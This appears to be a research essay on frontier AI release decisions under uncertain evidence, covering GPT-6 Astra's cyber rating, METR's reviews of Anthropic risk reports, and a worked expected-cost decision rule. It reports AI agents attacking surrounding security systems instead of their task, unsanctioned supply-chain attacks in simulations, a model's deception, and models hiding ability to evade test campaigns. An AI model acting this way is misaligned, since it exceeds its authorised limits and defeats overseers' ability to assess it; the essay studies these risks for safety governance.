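By September 1, OpenAI had enough evidence to rate Astra Critical. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, using far less text, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating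 system from an ordinary user account.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category. OpenAI's own evidence was enough to meet its threshold, which doesn't require success at the hardest tasks anyone can devise. A developer looking for one missing ability could have used the failures in the top category to argue for a lower rating.

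The Critical rating delayed the release only briefly. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on August 28, and it announced the rating together with its conclusion that Astra's safeguards were adequate for release. In tests with prompts designed to bypass its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made eight would have a 51% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. The case for release therefore depended heavily on other safeguards, such as filters and monitoring of high-risk accounts. OpenAI also planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. It acknowledged that the restrictions would hinder some defensive work, so some of the harm of a false pause remained even after release.

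OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Finding no attacks in 50 such tests, for example, would still leave an upper bound of about 6% on the attack rate. The UK's AI Security Institute later reported, on September 28, that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that others rely on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results can be correct, because a model may respect the limits in one environment and ignore them in another, so OpenAI's result was weaker evidence about Astra's general behaviour than it looked.

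The institute's December results supported the Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute had spent five months building the simulated network, and its chief executive had expected it to resist attack for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, at a median cost of $429. The 12 successes put the 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate against that network at 78%, but attacks on one network provide much less evidence about the "many" hardened systems in OpenAI's definition.

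These results can't show whether OpenAI was right to release either model. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the testers disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so they measured the models' ability but not the protection in the versions people use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) warns against concluding that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. The results also came out about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

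In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model between those two, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision shows that OpenAI will cancel a launch over test results, but it reveals little about how the company treats uncertain evidence of dangerous capability.

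### METR's check on Anthropic's judgments

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes also gave low risk as their best guess, but they based it mainly on the models' limited abilities and placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

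A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the methods could not have detected a higher risk. Suppose a developer's assessment finds low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A finding of low risk then has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, which lowers a 10% chance of high risk only to about 7%. METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic will also stop applying as models become more capable, because those models could do more harm if they were misaligned.

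Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they could not check evidence that Anthropic had left out of it. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. Because the review was critical and Anthropic still allowed METR to publish it, it is more reassuring about the process than a favourable review would have been.

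A second METR team had much more access when it examined automated AI research. Anthropic publicly reported an acceleration below the factor of 2 that would meet its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

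If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.1 and there were no other evidence, there would be a 38% chance that the true factor was above 2. Under the expected-cost rule, a developer should treat the threshold as crossed at that probability unless L is below about 1.6.

### A threshold met on a forecast

Anthropic changed its conclusion within weeks. In a securities filing on October 26, 2026, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it announced that it had met the AI research threshold, a judgment based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress.

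The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before that last filing, reports that the model itself did not appear to have met the threshold. Both judgments can be correct, since expected progress also counts under the policy. Anthropic reasonably acted before it had proof, because benchmark scores reflect research done months earlier, and waiting for them to confirm an acceleration would delay the response.

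Outsiders can't check the forecast, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zinner notes that the missing material includes forecasts for future models, and that the November filing doesn't specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects or when. Anthropic says it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers. That concern is plausible, but the redactions leave the public unable to judge whether the company declared the threshold met too early or months too late.

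Meeting the threshold did not automatically require a pause, but on November 30 Amodei announced separate, voluntary restrictions. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. He said no incident had prompted the training delay. In August, Anthropic had said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

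The release pause requires Anthropic to improve its filters before it releases a new model, whatever the result of the next capability test. Under its earlier decisions, the company could release a new model once it judged the protections adequate for that model.

### Why doubt led to different decisions

Developers with unclear results applied safeguards immediately when the danger was biological misuse by customers and they already had filters. They delayed when the safeguards were not ready, or when the model could cause harm during training and testing, before any customer had access. They concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold when that threshold concerned AI research or new biological weapons, for which the evidence was mostly indirect.

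Filters are less of a burden to a developer than a pause, so it should need less evidence to add them. That can explain much of this pattern, but the same pattern would appear if developers preferred whichever conclusion let them keep releasing models. The developers released Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Opus 4.6, although they described their doubts in different ways. To tell the two explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how likely the developer thought each model was to be above the threshold, and how bad it thought a mistake would be. Neither company published those estimates with these decisions.

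The decisions on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's November pause suggest that developers don't always choose the convenient conclusion, because all three had a commercial cost. Astra is also the clearest example of a developer acting on preliminary evidence, since OpenAI tightened its controls more than three weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating.

The consequences written into a policy may also affect what a company is willing to conclude. Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met nine months after it removed its commitment to pause when protections were inadequate. Faster progress alone may explain the timing. But a company can more easily admit that it has crossed a threshold when the admission doesn't force it to stop, and the admission then does less to protect the public. A strict consequence gives the people who interpret ambiguous results a strong reason to find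 that the model is below the threshold.

### What the public record leaves out

Nobody can calculate a false-release rate from these cases, because that would require knowing which models were above their thresholds, and even the developer was unsure about Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. The absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence that false releases are rare. If each false release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack, there is a 99% chance that ten false releases would lead to none. False pauses are just as hard to count.

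The public cases are also a selected sample. A developer has good reasons to announce that it slowed down for safety, and fewer reasons to describe a close call that ended in an ordinary release. Decisions about internal models can be just as important, but outsiders see few of them. Anthropic's August report covers an unreleased system called Model 2, which also appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The public can't tell how many other models a developer tested and then abandoned, restricted or used only internally, so the eight known decisions can't show how often a company errs in either direction.

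Developers could recover some of the missing information by retesting old models with newer tools and better elicitation. If a model they had judged to be below a threshold turned out to be above it, they could count that judgment as an error. METR's second look at the July models comes closest to such a check, and it found that a threshold Anthropic had treated as uncrossed might already have been crossed.

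## What would a complete decision rule look like?

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model that might help people carry out serious cyber attacks. Every input in this example is invented. The developer puts the prior probability that the model is above the threshold at 5% and sets L at 1,000. It tests the model with expert campaigns. In each campaign, a new team starts from scratch and spends two weeks trying to get the model to complete a simulated attack. A team succeeds with 80% of models above the threshold and 10% of those below, and the campaigns are independent.

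### Release or pause

The prior odds are 1 to 19. A clean campaign multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and a successful one multiplies them by 0.8/0.1, or 8. When L is 1,000, the developer may release the model only if the odds are at most 1 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.1%.

Two clean campaigns lower the probability to 0.26%, and a third lowers it to 0.06%, so the developer needs three to release the model. A safe model has a 73% chance of passing all three. If the first campaign succeeds, the probability rises to 30%, and the developer needs five more clean campaigns, because four would leave it at 0.103%, just over the limit.

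### Adding restricted release

Suppose the developer can also limit release to vetted users, with filters and monitoring. These restrictions prevent 95% of the harm but make a safe model somewhat less useful.

| Action | Cost if above the threshold | Cost if below |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 1,000 | 0 |
| Restricted release | 50 | 0.1 |
| Pause | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold. Full release costs no more than restricted release when

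1,000p ≤ 50p + 0.1(1 − p),

which means odds of at most 0.1/950, or a probability of about 0.011%. Restricted release costs no more than a pause when

50p + 0.1(1 − p) ≤ 1 − p,

which means odds of at most 0.9/50, or a probability of about 1.8%. The developer should therefore release the model fully below 0.011%, restrict it between 0.011% and 1.8%, and pause above 1.8%.

The new option makes it easier to release the model in some form but harder to release it fully. One clean campaign lowers the probability to 1.2%, which is low enough for restricted release. Full release now takes five clean campaigns instead of three, because the alternative is now restricted release, which costs a tenth as much as a pause.

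### A model that evades every campaign

So far we have assumed that the campaigns are fully independent. Now suppose a model above the threshold has a 1% chance of evading all of them through the kind of shared failure described earlier. The table shows the probability that the model is above the threshold after a run of clean campaigns.

| Clean campaigns | No evasion | Best action | 1% chance of evasion | Best action |
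|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | Pause | 5% | Pause |
| 1 | 1.16% | Restrict | 1.20% | Restrict |
| 2 | 0.26% | Restrict | 0.32% | Restrict |
| 3 | 0.058% | Restrict | 0.13% | Restrict |
| 4 | 0.013% | Restrict | 0.093% | Restrict |
| 5 | 0.003% | Full release | 0.092% | Restrict |
| 6 | 0.0006% | Full release | 0.100% | Restrict |

With a 1% chance of evasion, no number of these campaigns can justify full release, because the probability never falls below about 0.09%, nearly nine times the limit. The developer would need other evidence that brings the chance of evasion below 0.1%, such as campaigns on a version of the model fine-tuned to show its full ability. When clean results can't certify safety at a feasible scale, Kaur recommends that the developer declare this and name the other evidence it relies on.

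A developer with a fixed risk target might never reach a decision here. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of regulating chemicals. One regulator acts only when it is confident that the risk is above or below a target, and otherwise asks for more data. The other picks the action with the lowest expected total cost, so it can always decide. In the AI example, a developer that insisted on a probability below 0.011% before any release would keep ordering campaigns forever, while one that compared costs would restrict the model.

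### When is another campaign worth the delay?

A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. Doctors have used this principle since the work of Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) applies it to tuberculosis. A doctor should test only when the disease is likely enough that a positive result would justify treatment, but not so likely that the patient should be treated even after a negative result. In the AI example, a first campaign can change the choice between restricting and pausing only if the prior is between about 0.2% and 7%.

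A campaign's value is how much it lowers the expected cost of the decision. At a 5% prior, the best action without testing is to pause, which has an expected cost of 0.95 units. The table shows what happens when the developer runs one campaign, then restricts the model if the campaign is clean or pauses if it succeeds.

| Result and true state | Chance | Cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, above the threshold | 1.0% | 50 | 0.52 |
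| Clean, below the threshold | 85.5% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Success, above the threshold | 4.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Success, below the threshold | 9.5% | 1 | 0.10 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.70 |

The campaign is worth 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 units. If a false pause lasts six months, two weeks of delay costs about 0.08 units. If fees bring the total cost of a campaign to 0.1 units, the first campaign is worth running.

Releasing the model with restrictions right after a clean first campaign has an expected cost of 0.70. A second campaign is worth even more than the first, because it would catch most of the dangerous models that the first one missed and lower the expected cost to 0.33. A third campaign is worth only about 0.06 units, even allowing for follow-up tests after an alarm, so the developer should stop at two and release the model with restrictions.

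The developer can run the third campaign after that release. The campaign then causes no delay and costs only its fee of about 0.02 units. Acting on an alarm would still prevent most of the harm if the harm builds up slowly and the developer can withdraw access.

Looking only one test ahead can be misleading. If the first campaign succeeds, the probability is 29%. Three clean results after that would permit restricted release, but one would still leave the probability far above 1.8%, so a single extra campaign seems worthless by itself. Planning for up to three more campaigns, and giving up at the next success, saves 0.35 units on average, which is more than the 0.23 units the testing uses.

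Hagiwara and colleagues find that in toxicity testing, a faster test can be worth more than a more precise one, because people remain exposed to a chemical while regulators test it and delay can harm them. This reason applies only partly to AI. Before an AI model is released, delay mainly hurts its developer and prospective users. After a restricted release, slow testing leaves people exposed, much as it does with a chemical already on the market.

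The developer should also ask whether a cheaper test would be as informative. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply a principle of EU law in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Under this principle, a regulator may require a test only if it is suitable, necessary and balanced. A test is necessary if no equally effective one imposes a lower burden. They compare three cyber tests. The cheapest works like the easy first-stage tests described earlier, because it shows the model which lines of code contain the flaw. The most expensive covers many realistic flaws. None of the three makes the others redundant, and Mougan and colleagues conclude that choosing between them still takes judgement.

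In the AI example, evasion is the main remaining uncertainty after three or four clean campaigns, so the developer should spend the money on a different kind of test.

### What to fix before the first campaign

The developer can now write the rule down:

- Release the model with restrictions if the first two campaigns are clean.
- If one of the first two succeeds, require three clean campaigns in total.
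- Pause after a second success.
- Do not release the model fully without separate evidence against evasion.

For simplicity, the rule stops testing at the second success, although in a few cases another campaign would be worth its cost. If the team changes its prompts or tools midway, it should restart the count of clean campaigns, as described earlier. The next table compares this rule with simpler plans, and the expected cost includes testing.

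| Plan | Models above the threshold released with restrictions | Models below it held back | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause without testing | 0% | 100% | 0.95 |
| One campaign | 21% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Two campaigns, both clean | 5.0% | 19% | 0.57 |
| The written rule | 6.2% | 4.4% | 0.52 |

Before the first result comes in, the developer needs to record the inputs and the reasons for them, including the prior, the costs, the two success rates and the chance of evasion. The developer should measure the 80% detection rate on a positive control and use a cautious lower bound. Publishing all this would be a large change. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one harm rate measurement that came with the exact numbers of both harmful results and trials.

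An error budget can forbid a release that the expected-cost rule would allow. Under the spending schedule described earlier, the twelfth model in a series may have a false-release rate of at most 0.021%. After five clean campaigns, an evasion chance of 0.05% would be low enough for full release on expected cost but would exceed that limit. The plan should say that the stricter limit applies. Never releasing anything would satisfy any budget, but Cho and Sun point out that such a rule has no practical value. They also prove that if a rule receives similar evidence for good and bad cases, it can't release the good ones often and the bad ones rarely. That applies to an evading model, which produces clean results at least as reliably as a safe one.

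Restricted releases of models above the threshold should be counted separately, because each would become a false release if its restrictions failed. Under the written rule, a model with a 5% prior has a 0.31% chance of both being above the threshold and getting a restricted release. Across 12 of these models, the chance of at least one such release is 3.7%.

It should be easy to override the rule to delay a release and hard to override it to allow one. OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs have some of these features. According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the argument, and any of them can veto the run.

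Suppose three reviewers each miss a serious flaw half the time and object to a sound release 10% of the time, independently of one another. If each has a veto, 12.5% of flawed releases get through, but 27% of sound ones are blocked. That trade-off is sensible when L is 1,000. In practice, the reviewers will be less independent because they work for the same company and read the same documents. Other developers provide less room for dissent. In Amazon's framework, senior leaders make the final decision after several reviews, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the framework only 10% for having designated people who can challenge management.

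Loosening the rule should require a written reason, approval from someone who isn't responsible for the product's revenue, and a public notice. The developer should not be able to change an input after a disappointing result and apply the new value to the same model.

The plan also has to state what would reopen the decision after release. In the example, one credible success by an outside team after two clean campaigns raises the probability from 0.32% to 2.0%. This exceeds the 1.8% limit, so the developer should withdraw access while it investigates. A new way around the filters can also reopen the decision, even if estimates of the model's ability stay the same. If it cut the protection from 95% to about 48%, pausing would become the action with the lowest expected loss.

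The developer also has to respond before the harm occurs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that keeps paying testers to look for ways around its safeguards after release. If they find one, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation with illustrative inputs, risk exceeded the limit three months after the discovery of a method that defeated all the safeguards. A month was fast enough because the simulated attackers needed a long time to succeed, but it would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days.

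### Which inputs change the decision?

The next table varies one input at a time. The third column gives the values for which two clean campaigns still lead to restricted release. The last column gives the values for which enough clean campaigns would permit full release. When L changes, the restrictions still prevent 95% of the harm.

| Input | Invented value | Restricted release after two clean campaigns | Full release possible |
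|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% | 0.17% to 23% | 0.6% or lower |
| Cost ratio (L) | 1,000 | 33 to about 5,600 | 114 or lower |
| Harm prevented by restrictions | 95% | At least 72% | Below 11% |
| Cost of restricting a safe model | 0.1 | At most 0.84 | 0.87 or higher |
| Success rate, above the threshold | 80% | At least 48% | Never |
| Success rate, below the threshold | 10% | At most 62% | Never |
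| Chance of evasion | 1% | At most 25% | Below 0.1% |

Restricted release looks like a safe choice, because people could disagree about L by a factor of five, or about the prior by a factor of four, and still agree on it. Better campaigns alone would never be enough for full release, even if they caught every model that didn't evade them, so the developer would learn more from studying evasion.

Two entries in the last column imply that worse restrictions can justify full release. This is because, if restrictions barely reduce harm or cost nearly as much as a pause, the developer is back to choosing between full release and a pause. The limit for full release then returns to about 0.1%, which four clean campaigns are just enough to meet.

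Varying one input at a time can make a decision look more secure than it is. Suppose the prior is 10%, L is 2,000, the campaigns detect 60% of dangerous models, and the restrictions prevent 90% of the harm. Changed alone, each of these values would still support restricted release. Together, they leave a 2.3% chance that the model is above the threshold after two clean campaigns, while the limit for restricted release falls to 0.45%, so the developer should pause. A sensitivity analysis therefore needs to include plausible combinations of values, especially since an optimistic developer is likely to err in the same direction on several inputs.

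### Explicit rules or structured judgement?

An explicit rule helps partly because people are bad at combining probabilities and costs. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed studies of when doctors should treat suspected tuberculosis without a firm diagnosis. The calculated threshold for treatment was a 2% to 3% chance of disease, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. In the two studies that allowed a comparison, the threshold calculated from the doctors' own risk estimates was similar to the one calculated from published figures. The gap appeared when the doctors combined those estimates into a threshold themselves.

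In AI release, as in tuberculosis, missing a real danger does much more harm than a false alarm. If a release committee set its threshold for pausing at a 20% chance of danger by instinct, it would release the example model with restrictions before any testing, at an expected cost of 2.6 units, compared with 0.95 for pausing. After two clean campaigns, a 0.32% chance of danger may feel negligible, but full release would have an expected cost of 3.2 units, compared with 0.26 for restricted release.

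The doctors may have had reasons that the calculations left out. Some gave extra weight to deaths caused by unnecessary treatment. In a Rwandan study of 28 health workers, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below their intuitive threshold of 52.5%. The evidence is also about doctors, and nobody has run the same comparison with people who approve AI releases.

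Explicit rules can go wrong in ways that a sensible person would notice. In the example, a model with a perfect record can never qualify for full release because it might be evading the campaigns. But if the first campaign succeeds and the next six are clean, the calculated probability falls to 0.005%, which permits full release. This happens because the rule assumes that a model evades either every campaign or none, so one success rules out evasion and the six clean results count at full strength. A reviewer should ask whether the model began hiding its ability after the first campaign, but a developer following the rule mechanically would go ahead with full release.

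Reviewers can use a safety case to question such assumptions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. The developer starts with a broad claim, divides it into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence. Clymer and colleagues' example includes the claims that the test requests resemble those of real attackers, that the testers are more capable than novices, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The evidence for the second claim is that the developer pays testers large sums for getting past the safeguards and gives them no shares in the company.

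A safety case can also contain a numerical rule. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that may deploy its model only if the expected harm the model adds is below a set limit. They estimate that harm from the number of attempted attacks, the damage from a successful one, and the extra time attackers need to get around the safeguards. But they call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and the only evidence for several central claims is expert assessment. Using numbers makes the argument easier to check, but it doesn't make those assessments more reliable.

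Written arguments have their own weaknesses. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. OpenAI acknowledges that new complexity at each level of capability makes safety cases hard to apply rigorously to AI. A persuasive document may also reveal little about whether the person approving it understands the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a growing problem as developers work faster and use AI to write the documents.

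Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers show they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what would happen if conditions changed, challenge it and revise it. Decision-makers would also have to record what they don't understand and whether it matters. For the example model, a reviewer might have to predict how a third clean campaign would change the probability, or explain why a tenth would not permit full release. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company and found that it could improve the safety argument itself. They have not yet tested whether it can distinguish decision-makers who understand a case from those who don't.

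When L is high, the explicit rule should set the most permissive action allowed, and the safety case should justify the rule's inputs. Reviewers who doubt the safety case could then choose a more cautious action immediately. Those who think the rule is too strict should have to say which input is wrong and produce new evidence for changing it. In the example, a reviewer who wants full release would have to show that the chance of evasion is below 0.1%, and the team's confidence would not be enough.
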